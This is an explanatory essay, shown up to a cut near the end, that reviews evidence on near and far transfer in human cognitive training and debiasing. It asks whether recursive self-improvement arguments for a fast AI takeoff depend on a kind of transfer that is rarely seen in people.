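# Why training rarely raises people's general learning ability, and whether AI systems differ

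## What transfer means and why it matters for self-improving AI

Transfer of learning, or transfer, is the effect that learning one task has on how well someone performs or learns another. Someone who learns to drive one car can drive most others, and someone who can cook spaghetti Bolognese will find chicken pasta easier to learn. For over a century, psychologists have studied how far such benefits extend. Much of the interest comes from the hope that the right exercise might make people better at learning in general, but the results have mostly been disappointing. People who practise a memory exercise get much better at it and somewhat better at other memory exercises, but show little sign of improving at anything else.

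A common argument about artificial intelligence (AI) is that a system good enough at AI research will produce a better AI system, which will produce a better one again, until the latest system outdoes people at nearly everything. This process is called recursive self-improvement. But if a person's gains at one mental task stay close to that task, it is not obvious why a machine's gains at AI research should spread to chemistry or military strategy. They might, because people and AI systems learn in different ways, and whatever limits transfer in people may be absent in machines. To judge whether it is, one has to know what the human limit consists of and what causes it.

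### Transfer and how psychologists measure it

Near transfer is transfer to tasks similar to the trained one, such as using an iPhone after learning to use a Samsung phone. Far transfer is transfer to tasks that share little with the trained one. It would occur, for example, if learning Latin made a pupil better at mathematics. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) pooled experiments on chess, music and memory training and concluded that far transfer rarely occurs.

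No sharp line divides near from far transfer. Two tasks can share a subject but differ in their setting or in the time that passes between them. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), a research review, sets out nine such dimensions and rejects the idea of a single number for the size of far transfer. It also finds substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, so the claim that far transfer does not happen is too strong. Interpreting any particular result requires knowing what people practised and what the researchers then tested.

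Learning ability is how quickly and how well a learner acquires new skills, as distinct from the skills it already has. If two people start Spanish from nothing and study the same number of hours a week, and one can hold a conversation after six months while the other needs two years, the faster one has more learning ability, at least for languages. Measuring learning ability directly is slow because researchers have to teach participants something new and track their progress, so they commonly use quicker tests instead.

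Working memory is the limited store in which a person holds and manipulates information for a few seconds. People use it to add 47 and 38 in their heads, because they have to remember the partial sum while they finish the calculation. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar reasoning problems. A typical test item shows a grid of figures with one missing, and the test-taker has to work out the pattern and pick the missing figure. Sala and Gobet note that general abilities like these predict how well people do at school and at work, which is why raising them through practice looked attractive.

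An effect size is the difference between the average scores of the trained and control groups, measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely scores spread. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so an effect size of 0.2 on an IQ test is 3 points. An active control group does some other engaging activity, so that both groups have the same expectations and get the same attention. If one class learns the violin, for example, an active control class might take drama lessons, while a passive one would carry on as before. The type of control group makes a large difference to the results. In the music experiments that Sala and Gobet pooled, children who had lessons beat passive control groups by 0.25 standard deviations and active ones by 0.03. Compared with active controls, working-memory training had an effect of 0.44 on other memory tasks and 0.05 on tasks less similar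 to the training.

Two abilities can be correlated across a population even if training one does not improve the other. Chess players score about half a standard deviation above non-players on tests of cognitive ability, and stronger players score higher than weaker ones. But chess lessons do not reliably raise the scores of the children who take them, so Sala and Gobet think it more likely that clever people take up chess and do well at it than that chess makes people cleverer.

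### How a language model is made

Most of the AI systems at issue today are built around a language model, which is a neural network made of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. The model gets its abilities from training rather than from hand-written instructions. Training runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors.

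Pretraining is the first and broadest stage, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this stage involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on a narrower set of examples. A model that can process images, for instance, might be fine-tuned on medical images paired with their diagnoses. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model is rewarded according to the outcomes of its own attempts. For example, it tries mathematics problems, an automatic check marks its answers, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to the correct ones.

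Developers build a program called a scaffold around the finished model to supply it with prompts, tools and memory. They can change the scaffold without retraining the model. A scaffold can include a web browser, a file of notes and a standing instruction to test code before handing it in.

Fine-tuning and RL are the closest counterparts to the experiments on people, because a learner that already knows a great deal practises something narrow, and researchers can then test whether it has improved at anything else. Changing the scaffold is more like giving a person a notebook and a checklist. Pretraining has no good human counterpart, since it builds most of a model's abilities together from text on almost every subject. It is weak evidence about this kind of transfer because a model trained on so many subjects can do well at all of them without any one skill having helped another.

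### Four things that can change in a learner

A learner can improve through a change in its knowledge, strategies, learning rule or size. A learning rule is the procedure that turns experience into changes in a system's parameters (in a language model, the weights).

| What changes | In a person | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Facts, vocabulary, practised routines | What training has stored in the weights; notes in the scaffold's memory |
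| Strategies | Study methods, checklists, habits of checking one's work | Instructions and tool routines in the scaffold; habits of reasoning that RL has built into the weights |
| Learning rule | The way connections between brain cells change with experience | The algorithm that updates the weights, and the target or reward it works towards |
| Size | The number of brain cells and connections | The number of weights, and the computing power available to run and train them |

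Training mainly changes a person's knowledge and strategies. A statistics course adds knowledge, while advice to self-test instead of rereading changes a study strategy. Both physically change the brain, but neither gives it a new way to store what it learns or makes it substantially larger.

Much the same holds for history as a whole, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008). Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has been one of the main proponents of the view that AI could improve itself very fast. He argued that people accumulated knowledge, including knowledge about how to get knowledge, such as the methods of science and the division of work among specialists, while human cognition itself stayed roughly constant over the last ten thousand years. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he added that people could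 never use the gains from farming, science or computing to build bigger brains, faster neurons or better low-level algorithms in the brain, whereas an AI system could make the equivalent improvements to itself.

Yudkowsky himself pointed out that access to these things does not guarantee a gain. An optimising compiler, for example, rewrites programs so that they run faster. When applied to its own code, it becomes faster once, by perhaps 50 per cent, but then never improves again and gets no better at anything else.

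The four categories overlap in places. A language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Pretraining therefore put some of the model's ability to learn into its weights, along with facts. Knowledge also speeds up learning in people. Someone who knows Italian, for example, will learn Spanish faster. This is a real gain in learning ability, but it is limited to subjects similar to what the person already knows.

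### The takeoff argument in steps

The classic statement of how AI could improve itself comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

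Good's machine is better than people at everything from the start, because he defined it that way, and so the question of transfer never comes up. It does come up once the starting point is lower. Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" in 1998 for a system that begins the process. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he accepted as roughly his meaning a summary in which the seed is only slightly better than people at general problem-solving. One can start lower still, with a system that is good at AI research and unremarkable elsewhere. The argument then runs like this:

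1. People build an AI system that is better than they are at AI research.
2. That system builds a successor that is better at AI research again.
3. The cycle repeats many times, and the gains do not dwindle away.
4. As ability at AI research rises, other abilities rise with it.
5. AI systems therefore end up far beyond people at nearly everything, and if each round is quick, they get there soon.

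Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and a fast takeoff takes months or less.

The argument needs transfer at step 4, where a gain in the ability to do AI research must lead to a gain in other abilities. It also needs a smaller amount inside the loop, because AI research takes different skills and each generation of systems will face different problems from the last. Step 4 is easy to miss because people usually call what grows "intelligence", which already sounds general. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a critique of the argument, explicitly identifies what grows as the general intelligence of artificial agents.

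*The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), states the argument without that word. G measures an ability that can be used to increase itself, such as programming, and G′ measures the highest G that a system can build into another system. An explosion in G requires that people can build a system with more G than they have, and that from there on G′ rises at least in proportion to G. If the first system has δ times the G of its human designers, each later generation has at least δ times the G of the one before, and after n generations G is at least δⁿ times the human level. With δ = 1.1, a gain of 10 per cent per generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. If each gain is instead half the previous one (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), G levels off about 21 per cent above the human level.

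This calculation doesn't cover abilities such as chemistry or diplomacy, so Chalmers needed a further premise to include them. Let H measure some other ability that people care about. G must "loosely track" H, which means that for any level of H there is some level of G above which every system in the chain has at least that much H. This requirement is mild, since it allows an enormous rise in G to produce only a small rise in H. It can still fail, because a line of systems might become superb at programming but stay mediocre at scientific or social problems. Chalmers listed this as a "correlation obstacle". He regarded the strength of these correlations as an open question, but suspected that they would be strong enough to make the explosion interesting.

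The chess results are a reason for some caution about that suspicion. Programming ability and other reasoning abilities may well be correlated across people, or across the AI systems that exist at a given time. But a self-improving system would be deliberately raising one of them, and when people do that, their other abilities tend to stay the same.

Chalmers also noted that a system with high G need not be good at chemistry itself if it can build another system that is. Learning to program doesn't teach a person chemistry, but an AI researcher, human or artificial, can train a model on chemistry. This approach still requires skill at designing learners to transfer from one field to the next, and the new model needs something to learn chemistry from.

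### Four proposed causes of the human limit

Whether the limits on transfer in people count against a fast AI takeoff depends on what causes them. The four main explanations could all be true, and some would limit an AI system more than others.

One possible explanation is that people learn skills in specific pieces, so a chess master's strength lies largely in knowing tens of thousands of patterns on the chessboard, which are useless elsewhere. Another is that there may be no single ability to raise, and "general intelligence" names a pattern in test scores across people rather than one underlying thing that exercise could strengthen. People may also be unable to rebuild the brain they learn with, so they can add knowledge and strategies while its learning rule and size stay nearly fixed. Or the obstacle may lie in the world more than in the learner, because every field needs its own practice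 and feedback, and even a brilliant newcomer to chemistry has to find out which reactions work.

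## What happens when people train memory, attention and reasoning

All four explanations have to account for the same experimental results. In a typical experiment, people practise a mental exercise for several weeks and then take tests they have not practised. Researchers have concentrated on working memory because it correlates strongly with fluid intelligence. Solving a reasoning puzzle with many parts also seems to require keeping those parts in mind, so more working memory ought to help with almost anything. This made working memory exercises a promising way to try to raise general ability.

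### The dual n-back experiments

The exercise behind the best-known claim is called the dual n-back. Every few seconds, a square lights up on a grid and a voice speaks a letter at the same time. When n is 2, the player presses one key if the square is where it was two turns earlier, and a different key if the letter is the same as it was two turns earlier.

If the letters are K, T, K, R, T, the player should press the letter key on the third turn, because K also appeared two turns before. The player should not press it on the fifth turn, because the earlier T appeared three turns before. The squares follow a separate sequence, so on every turn the player has to compare, drop the oldest item and move the rest along for both sequences at once. The program raises n when the player does well and lowers it when the player does badly, so the exercise stays hard as the player improves.

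Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues (2008), in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory*, had four groups of adults do this for 8, 12, 17 or 19 days. Each group had a control group that did no training. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, a later paper that reviews the experiment, reports that the training took about 25 minutes a day. Most participants took a figure-pattern test before and after the training period. The trained groups did better than the controls on the second test, and training accounted for 7 per cent of the variance in scores. People who trained for more days gained more. Jaeggi and colleagues concluded that people can raise their fluid intelligence without practising the tests that measure it, "opening a wide range of applications".

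Such a test measures learning ability only indirectly. Still, a real gain on it from an exercise with squares and letters would have been far transfer, and the link between the gain and the amount of training made chance seem a less likely explanation.

The experiment was small, though, with 11, 8 and 7 people in the groups that trained for 12, 17 and 19 days. Rodas, Asimakopoulou and Greene (2024), in *Can we enhance working memory?*, rated it as having a high risk of bias because its researchers had not assigned people to groups at random. The controls did nothing between the two tests, and not everyone took the same figure-pattern test, which makes it harder to compare one length of training with another.

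Thomas Redick and colleagues (2013) ran one of the better-controlled attempts to repeat the result. They gave 24 young adults 20 sessions of dual n-back and compared them with an active and a passive control group. The trained group got much better at the n-back, but its scores on the ability tests did not rise more than the control groups' scores.

*Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* describes a similar trial, in which the active control group spent its 20 sessions practising a visual attention task that also grew harder as people improved. Both groups got much better at the task they practised and kept that improvement for at least six months. Neither improved on tests of fluid intelligence, processing speed, reading or even other kinds of working memory. Lawlor-Savage and Goghari (2016), in *Dual N-Back Working Memory Training in Healthy Adults*, compared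 the exercise with processing-speed training in 57 people aged 30 to 60 and again found no improvement in working memory, processing speed or fluid intelligence.

These trials were better designed than the original but still small enough to miss a modest effect. Owen and colleagues (2010) avoided that problem by recruiting 11,430 viewers of a British science programme for six weeks of online training. According to The Hospitalist, a medical newspaper, one group of 4,678 practised reasoning, planning and problem-solving, and another of 4,014 practised short-term memory, attention, visuospatial tasks and mathematics. The 2,738 controls looked up answers to questions on the internet.

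People improved at every task they practised. On separate benchmark tests, all three groups, including the controls, improved by between 0.01 and 0.22 standard deviations, according to the medical news outlet MDedge, and people who had done more sessions did no better. With groups this large, two of them would rarely differ by more than about 0.05 standard deviations by chance, so even a small benefit should have been visible.

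One of the benchmark tests was paired-associates learning, in which people learn which items go together. It comes closer to measuring learning ability than a reasoning test does, because people have to learn something new during the test. Neither kind of training improved performance on it. The trial's weaknesses were that people trained at home, unsupervised and not for very long, and that more people dropped out of the control group than the training groups. The trial doesn't rule out a benefit from longer or more intensive practice.

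### How training that does nothing can appear to work

Many experiments reported far transfer, but passive control groups and selective publication can together produce such results even if training causes little or no far transfer.

Suppose a training programme does nothing for reasoning, and researchers test people's reasoning before and after it. Everyone scores 3 points higher the second time because they have seen that kind of test before. People who have spent five weeks on a demanding programme also expect to have improved, so they try harder, which adds another 3 points. The trained group gains 6 points and a passive control group gains 3. If the test's standard deviation is 15 points, the 3-point difference is an effect size of 0.2. An active control group with the same expectations would also gain 6 points, and the effect size would be zero.

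Suppose ten teams run this trial with active controls and 20 people in each group, about the median group size in the trials that Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019) pooled in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*. Because the programme does nothing, chance scatters the ten results around zero: −0.5, −0.4, −0.3, −0.1, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. If the three teams with the worst results never publish, the other seven average 0.17. If all ten teams had used passive controls, each result would be 0.2 higher, and the seven published ones would average 0.37, which journal readers would see as a respectable effect.

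Small groups make this worse. Sala and colleagues calculated that a trial with 20 people per group will reliably detect an effect only if it is around 0.8 or 0.9 standard deviations, or at least 12 IQ points. Few people think a few weeks of exercises could raise scores that much. To detect a more believable effect of 0.3 standard deviations, a trial would need about 175 people per group, and almost none has had that many.

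### The pooled results

Three large analyses have tried to overcome these problems. Sala and colleagues' second-order meta-analysis pools the results of other meta-analyses, which themselves pool individual trials. It covers 332 samples and 21,968 people of all ages. *Working memory training does not enhance older adults' cognitive skills* (2019), by the same group, covers 43 studies and 2,140 people aged about 60 and over. Rodas and colleagues analyzed healthy adults aged 18 to 64 and separated results on near-copies of the trained task from results on other memory tests. The table gives the average effect sizes before any correction for unpublished studies.

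| Analysis | Trained task or a near-copy | Other memory tasks | Tests outside memory, any control group | Tests outside memory, active control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sala and colleagues, all ages | – | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Sala and colleagues, older adults | 0.877 | 0.274 | 0.121 | −0.008 |
| Rodas and colleagues, adults aged 18 to 64 | 1.14 | 0.18 | 0.007 (fluid intelligence only) | – |

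These analyses draw partly on the same trials, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. But the gains shrink steeply from left to right. If each test were scaled like an IQ test, the trained adults in Rodas and colleagues' analysis would have gained about 17 points on a task nearly identical to the one they practised, fewer than 3 on a different test of working memory, and a tenth of a point on fluid intelligence. The fluid-intelligence figure comes from 33 comparisons with 2,729 people. Its 95 per cent confidence interval is −0.105 to 0.118 standard deviations, so an average gain of more than about 2 IQ points is unlikely.

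Gains also shrink among memory tests as the tests become less like the trained task. Older adults improved by 0.345 on variants of the trained task, by 0.225 on other standard tests of short-term and working memory, and by 0.191 on tests such as recalling a list of words.

In the older adults, training had an apparent far-transfer effect, outside memory, of 0.262 compared with passive controls, who did nothing demanding, and −0.008 compared with active controls, who did something demanding. This is the pattern we would expect from the made-up example. However, the type of control group may not explain the whole difference, because ten of the 43 studies came from one laboratory in Padua, which never used active controls and also gave much shorter training than other laboratories.

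Rodas and colleagues found that gains on working-memory tests were 0.19 against either type of control, which fits the example less well. Expectation may matter less than critics of the field assume, at least for memory tests. The result for fluid intelligence was close to zero even with both types of control group pooled, so it doesn't depend on how much expectation matters.

Sala and colleagues also corrected their all-ages figures for unpublished studies, which lowered the effect outside memory to 0.01 against active controls. When the first statistical check found no sign of a real effect, they generally used whichever corrected estimate was closest to zero. This pulls the averages towards zero and may make different kinds of training look more alike than they are. It makes little difference here, since the uncorrected figure was only 0.03. The main exception is adults under 60 or so,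 for whom the uncorrected effect was 0.09, with a confidence interval just above zero.

Near transfer is therefore real, but it isn't obvious what improves. A better score on a new memory test could mean that the person's working memory has grown, or only that they have learned how to do that kind of test. With active controls and the correction for unpublished studies, the effect on other memory tasks was 0.49 in typically developing children and 0.14 in adults. Sala and colleagues suggest that children gained more because they pick up new skills faster. If so, near transfer partly reflects the learning ability people had before training, and isn't evidence that training increased it.

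Even for improving working memory, memory exercises may be no better than other kinds of training. *Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults* (Syed, Lum and colleagues, 2024) combined six meta-analyses of randomised trials of memory exercises, mindfulness, physical activity and video games. Working memory improved, with an average effect size of 0.335, and no type of training was significantly better than the others. However, six meta-analyses are too few to reveal small differences between the types.

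### Whether harder practice spreads further

Even if the average effect of training is close to zero, one type of training could still be useful. In *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for such a difference between two types of memory exercise. In a span task, people hold a list in memory briefly and then recall it. In an updating task, such as the n-back, they have to keep replacing the items they hold in memory with new ones. If transfer depended only on how similar two tasks are, practising either one should help equally with the other.

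Across 55 studies and 3,492 people, practising updating tasks improved performance on span tasks (effect size 0.176), while the effect of span practice on updating tasks was not distinguishable from zero (0.048). Fu and colleagues think this is because updating is more demanding and uses everything span tasks need, plus more. But the difference between the two directions was not quite statistically significant (p = .073). It was much clearer in people under 18 (0.362 against −0.056), although only nine studies tested them.

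Updating practice had an effect of 0.120 on outcomes outside memory, which included mental speed, self-control, intelligence tests, mathematics and school achievement, while span practice had an effect of 0.008. This difference also fell a little short of significance (p = .076). If demanding practice does transfer more widely, it matters what a learner practises, and this could be relevant to AI systems that practise AI research, since that work is demanding.

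That 0.120 may overstate the benefit, because studies needed a control group to qualify, but not an active one. In Sala and colleagues' all-ages analysis, an effect of the same size, 0.12, fell to 0.03 when only active control groups were counted. Rodas and colleagues pooled trials in which the n-back was the most common single exercise, and found no rise in fluid intelligence. Even if the 0.120 is accurate, it amounts to less than 2 points on an IQ test.

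### Chess, music and video games

The second-order meta-analysis found little evidence that activities people take up for their own sake, such as chess and music, work better than exercises designed to train the mind. An earlier estimate of the pooled effect of chess lessons on children's school and cognitive test scores was 0.34. Sala and colleagues dropped 18 of the 24 studies behind it, mostly because they had no test before the lessons, relied on questionnaires or let the chess players select themselves, and added three others. The effect fell to 0.13, and to 0.05 in the three of these nine studies that had active controls. Music lessons had an effect of 0.19 overall and almost none against active controls.

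Fast action games looked more promising because players must track several things at once and respond quickly. Sala, Tatlidil and Gobet (2018), in *Video game training does not enhance cognitive ability*, found that playing had little or no effect on cognitive test scores. Another meta-analysis, described by Syed and colleagues, found a small to medium benefit for information processing, but it included games that involve physical exercise, so it is hard to tell what the games themselves contributed. All these outcomes are test scores or school marks taken soon after training, and none measures how quickly the players could learn something new.

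### Evidence that some training reaches further

Some researchers dispute that far transfer is null. Gobet and Sala, in *Cognitive training*, single out a 2019 article by 48 researchers, led by Shawn Green, who argue that each programme is different and will have its own pattern of effects. If so, an average across programmes is a poor guide to the effects of any one. *How to build better memory training games*, whose authors favour n-back training, likewise attributes some of the conflicting results to differences in training schedules, outcome measures and participants.

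Gobet and Sala answer that results vary by chance even when the true effect is the same everywhere. They borrow an example from a statistics textbook, in which a computer generated the results of 30 studies from a single true correlation of 0.33 between job satisfaction and commitment to an employer. The studies' correlations range from −0.10 to 0.56, and one can easily find patterns in them, such as a stronger link in large organisations, that are due only to chance. Gobet and Sala found that chance could explain all the variation in far transfer between types of training, and concluded that the effect is zero for all of them.

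That conclusion may be slightly too strong. Rodas and colleagues estimated that 44 per cent of the variation among their fluid-intelligence results was not due to chance. Although the gains and losses cancelled out, the trials differed in some way that affected their results, whether in the training, the participants or the quality of the experiment.

Training several abilities together is one candidate for producing broader gains. Nguyen, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *A comparison of single-domain and multidomain executive functions cognitive training*, review some encouraging trials in older people. In one, groups trained self-control, movement, navigation or all three together, and only the group that trained all three improved on untrained tests of attention. In another, a driving game that made players do two things at once improved sustained attention and working memory. But Rodas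 and colleagues found that programmes training several abilities improved working memory no more than a single exercise did.

The most striking results come from ACTIVE (Advanced Cognitive Training for Independent and Vital Elderly), a large American trial. Researchers randomly assigned older people to memory, reasoning or speed-of-processing training, or to a no-contact control group. *Chronic pain and subjective memory problems are dynamic risk factors*, which uses the trial's data, describes the procedure. People trained in small groups for ten sessions of 60 to 75 minutes. The memory group learned mnemonics, the reasoning group solved problems with serial patterns, and the speed group practised identifying visual information that appeared for shorter and shorter times. Some of the trained participants had booster sessions about one and three years later.

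*Effects of Computerized Cognitive Training on Vesicular Acetylcholine Transporter Levels*, a study of computerised training in healthy older adults, summarises follow-up studies of the speed group. They reported that over ten years the group had 29 to 48 per cent less dementia, depending on how many hours people had trained, and 48 per cent fewer at-fault car crashes. A twenty-year follow-up by Norma Coe and colleagues (2026), using medical insurance records, found about 25 per cent fewer dementia diagnoses among people who had speed training plus boosters. Speed training without boosters made no clear difference, nor did memory or reasoning training.

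These outcomes matter more to most people than a score on a puzzle. But there are reasons for caution. The researchers offered boosters only to people who had attended at least eight of the ten sessions, and those people may have been healthier to begin with. That can't easily explain the whole result, because the same rule applied to the memory and reasoning groups, which did not benefit. The control group was also given no alternative activity. And driving is more like the speed exercise than it seems, since both involve noticing things quickly across a wide field of view.

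Even if the speed training did everything its supporters think, that would not show that it made people better learners. A dementia diagnosis indicates a severe loss of mental function and a crash record reflects how someone drives, so neither directly measures learning ability. Protecting an ability from decline is also different from raising it above its earlier level. Gobet and Sala include ACTIVE among the programmes that have not produced compelling evidence of far transfer.

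*The Impact of Working Memory Training on Children's Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills* (Berger, Fehr and colleagues, 2025) reports a school trial that tested more directly whether training improves general learning ability. For several weeks, some classes of German first-graders, aged six and seven, replaced part of their ordinary lessons with computerised working-memory exercises, while other classes kept their usual lessons. The trained children's working memory improved straight away. About a year later, they were also ahead in geometry, reading and a figure-pattern test of fluid intelligence, and these advantages had grown since the training ended. Three to four years after the training, they were roughly 16 percentage points more likely to enter the academic track of secondary school.

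If training improved the children's ability to learn, they should at first know no more geometry than their classmates, but learn more from each lesson and gradually pull ahead. Most other trials would have missed such an effect because they tested people as soon as training finished. Sala and colleagues left later tests out of their second-order analysis because there were so few.

The result could also have other explanations. The trained children became better at controlling their impulses, so they may have learned more because they sat still and listened. The comparison classes had only their normal lessons, and teachers and parents could know which children had trained. This is also a single trial, and many others found little or no effect. A repeat trial would settle the matter if the other classes got an equally novel computer programme and the researchers again waited a year or more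 before testing geometry.

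## What happens when people are taught to reason, to avoid biases or to learn

Memory training can improve reasoning only indirectly, by strengthening something that reasoning depends on. A teacher can teach reasoning directly by explaining a rule, showing where people tend to break it and setting exercises. A rule like "look for evidence against your own idea" is as useful to a doctor as to a car mechanic, so learning it might help in more situations than skill at remembering squares on a grid.

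### How debiasing training works

A cognitive bias is an error that people make in a predictable direction. Someone with confirmation bias, for example, looks mainly for evidence that supports what they already believe. Debiasing is training or instruction meant to reduce such errors.

In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested two forms of training to reduce bias, a 30-minute video and a computer game that took about an hour. An American intelligence research agency funded the work and picked six biases that affect intelligence analysts. The first experiment covered confirmation bias, the habit of explaining people's behaviour by their character rather than their circumstances, and the belief that one is less biased than other people. The second covered anchoring (giving too much weight to the first number or fact one comes across), judging how likely something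 is by how typical it looks, and assuming that others think and feel as one does. Each participant watched one video or played one game, once.

The videos defined the biases, gave examples and suggested remedies, such as considering other explanations. The games also led players to make the errors. In the first experiment's game, the player is an amateur detective who has to decide which evidence to look for after a neighbour disappears amid a fraud at a pharmaceutical company. After each level, experts explain the biases, and players see how biased their own decisions were. They then do practice problems and find out immediately whether they got them right.

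One type of problem in the game is a well-known card puzzle. Suppose four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the claim is that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many people turn over the A and the 4. But nothing on the back of the 4 could disprove the claim, whereas a vowel on the back of the 7 would. In another problem, a cake turns out well after the baker swaps three of the usual ingredients for margarine, honey and brown flour. To find out whether the honey was responsible, the baker should go back to sugar and keep the other two substitutes. Both problems require the player to look for a result that could prove the idea wrong.

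Morewedge and colleagues used sets of questions to measure people's biases before training, immediately afterwards, and again 8 weeks later in the first experiment or 12 weeks later in the second. Training with games reduced the biases by at least 32 per cent immediately and at least 24 per cent at the follow-up. Training with videos reduced them by at least 19 per cent both times. People also improved on kinds of problem that the training had not used.

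These are large and lasting effects for an hour of training. But people were answering questions about biases after a lesson on biases, and someone can recognise a textbook case of confirmation bias without noticing the same bias in their own thinking when choosing a house.

### The pooled evidence on debiasing

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials of debiasing in education, with 10,941 participants. The 41 trials that could be pooled had an average effect of Hedges' g = 0.26 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39), which would be a gain of about 4 points if a bias test were scaled like an IQ test. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias in its design, and there were some signs that disappointing results had gone unpublished, so the true effect may be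 smaller.

Michael Noetel, one of the researchers, told the University of Queensland (2025) that engaging practice with feedback works better than lessons that only explain what bias is. This is consistent with the games working better than the videos. The published abstract, however, leaves open which teaching methods work best and whether the gains improve decisions outside the classroom.

Few researchers have checked that second point. In *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) looked for experiments that either tested people at least two weeks after the training or measured their behaviour in a realistic setting unlike the training. Only 12 of the 52 papers they screened qualified. All 12 tested whether the effect lasted, but just one also tested whether it transferred to a different setting. Eleven of the 12 used games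 or videos, mostly aimed at the same few biases.

The other paper, *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, by Balazs Aczel and colleagues, describes three-hour group sessions for 100 Hungarian students, with another 54 as controls. Part of the training taught students to spot the same bias in situations that looked different. According to Korteling and colleagues, the only benefit that remained after four weeks was on a combined score for four statistical biases. No single bias showed a clear improvement.

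Korteling and colleagues suspect that people often learn a trick for one kind of question without changing their underlying decision-making. They trace many biases to the way the brain works. The brain links whatever a person has just heard to what they already know, and the person can't choose to keep it from affecting their next judgment. If this explanation is right, training can teach people to correct for a bias but can't remove its cause.

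### A test that students did not know was a test

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) reports the only transfer experiment in that review. Graduate business students in Paris could sign up to play the detective game on one of several dates. They also had to solve a business case in one of their ordinary classes. Different staff ran the game and the class, and nobody told the students that the two were connected. Depending on the date they had chosen, students had either already played the game when they solved the case or not yet played it. The analysis covers 290 students.

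In the case, each student runs a motor-racing team and must decide whether to race or withdraw. Racing looks profitable unless the engine fails. One chart shows the temperatures at which engines failed in earlier races, with no apparent pattern. A second chart shows the temperatures of the races without failures. Only a student who compares the two will see that failure is almost certain in that day's cold weather. The case is based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather in 1986, after which the shuttle broke apart.

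In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, 72.2 per cent of the untrained students made the wrong choice, which was to race, compared with 58.8 per cent of the trained ones. The article originally called this a 29 per cent reduction, but the journal's current abstract gives 19 per cent, which matches the two rates. The 19 per cent is the relative fall in the share of students who chose to race, a drop of about 13 students in every 100. Korteling and colleagues misread it as the share of students who benefited.

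Students who picked an early session might have been better decision-makers anyway. To check, Sellier and colleagues looked at the 50 students who trained within a day of the case, before or after it. Of those who trained before the case, 50 per cent chose to race, compared with 86 per cent of those who trained after it. Grades and admission-test scores did not predict the decision. Selection therefore seems unlikely to explain the result, although 50 students is a small sample.

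It is harder to tell what the students learned. The game had taught them to look for evidence against an idea, but in their written reasons the trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than the untrained students, and not clearly more against it. They discussed temperature no more than the untrained students did, and they were less confident in their answers. Withdrawing was the cautious choice, so the game may just have made them more cautious. Sellier and colleagues argue against this because the effect was still statistically significant after they controlled for confidence, but only narrowly (p = .047). A second case in which caution was the mistake would have been a better check.

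Even so, the setting, the subject and the form of the problem all differed from those in the game, and the effect was about as large in students who had played it six or seven weeks earlier. This is better evidence of transfer than almost anything in the research on memory training, but it comes from a single decision in one experiment.

### Teaching general rules

Korteling and colleagues counted one transfer study, but they included only experiments that explicitly targeted cognitive biases, which left out older work on statistics teaching. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught people the law of large numbers, the rule that a large sample is a better guide than a small one. They argued that people already have a rough version of this rule that isn't tied to any subject, so teaching can improve how they apply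 it in all subjects. After short lessons in the laboratory, people used statistical reasoning more often, and better, on everyday problems.

In another of their experiments, the researchers telephoned students on a statistics course and pretended to be conducting a survey about sport, so the students had no reason to connect the call with their course. One question was why baseball players with very high averages in the first two weeks of a season never keep them up. A statistical answer is that two weeks is a small sample, and some of those players have been lucky. Students at the end of the course were more likely to give this kind of answer than students at the beginning. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) reports effect sizes of 0.48 and 0.42 for two such questions.

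The law of large numbers may become harder to apply to new subjects as time passes. In a later experiment, Fong and Nisbett (1991) taught people the rule with examples from one field, such as sport, and tested them on that field and a different one. Right after training, people did equally well on both. Two weeks later, they did worse on the field they hadn't been trained on, although still better than people with no training.

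Bishop and colleagues tested much more training, a whole semester of critical thinking at an American university. The course taught five rules, including that a correlation doesn't prove a cause and that money already lost is no reason to continue a project. Students first met each rule in a case so easy that nearly everyone accepted it. For example, a young person is making a mistake by staying in a failing relationship because of the effort already spent on it. For the rest of the semester, the teacher mixed in harder cases and, when students broke a rule, reminded them of the easy case where they had accepted it.

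The experiment compared 113 students on this course with 284 on other philosophy courses. All the students read short arguments that broke one of the rules and rated how strong a reason each argument gave for accepting its conclusion, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (very strong). The table shows average ratings for the 94 students who also took a follow-up test with new questions 16 months later. Lower ratings are better, and both groups' averages started between 4.3 and 5.6.

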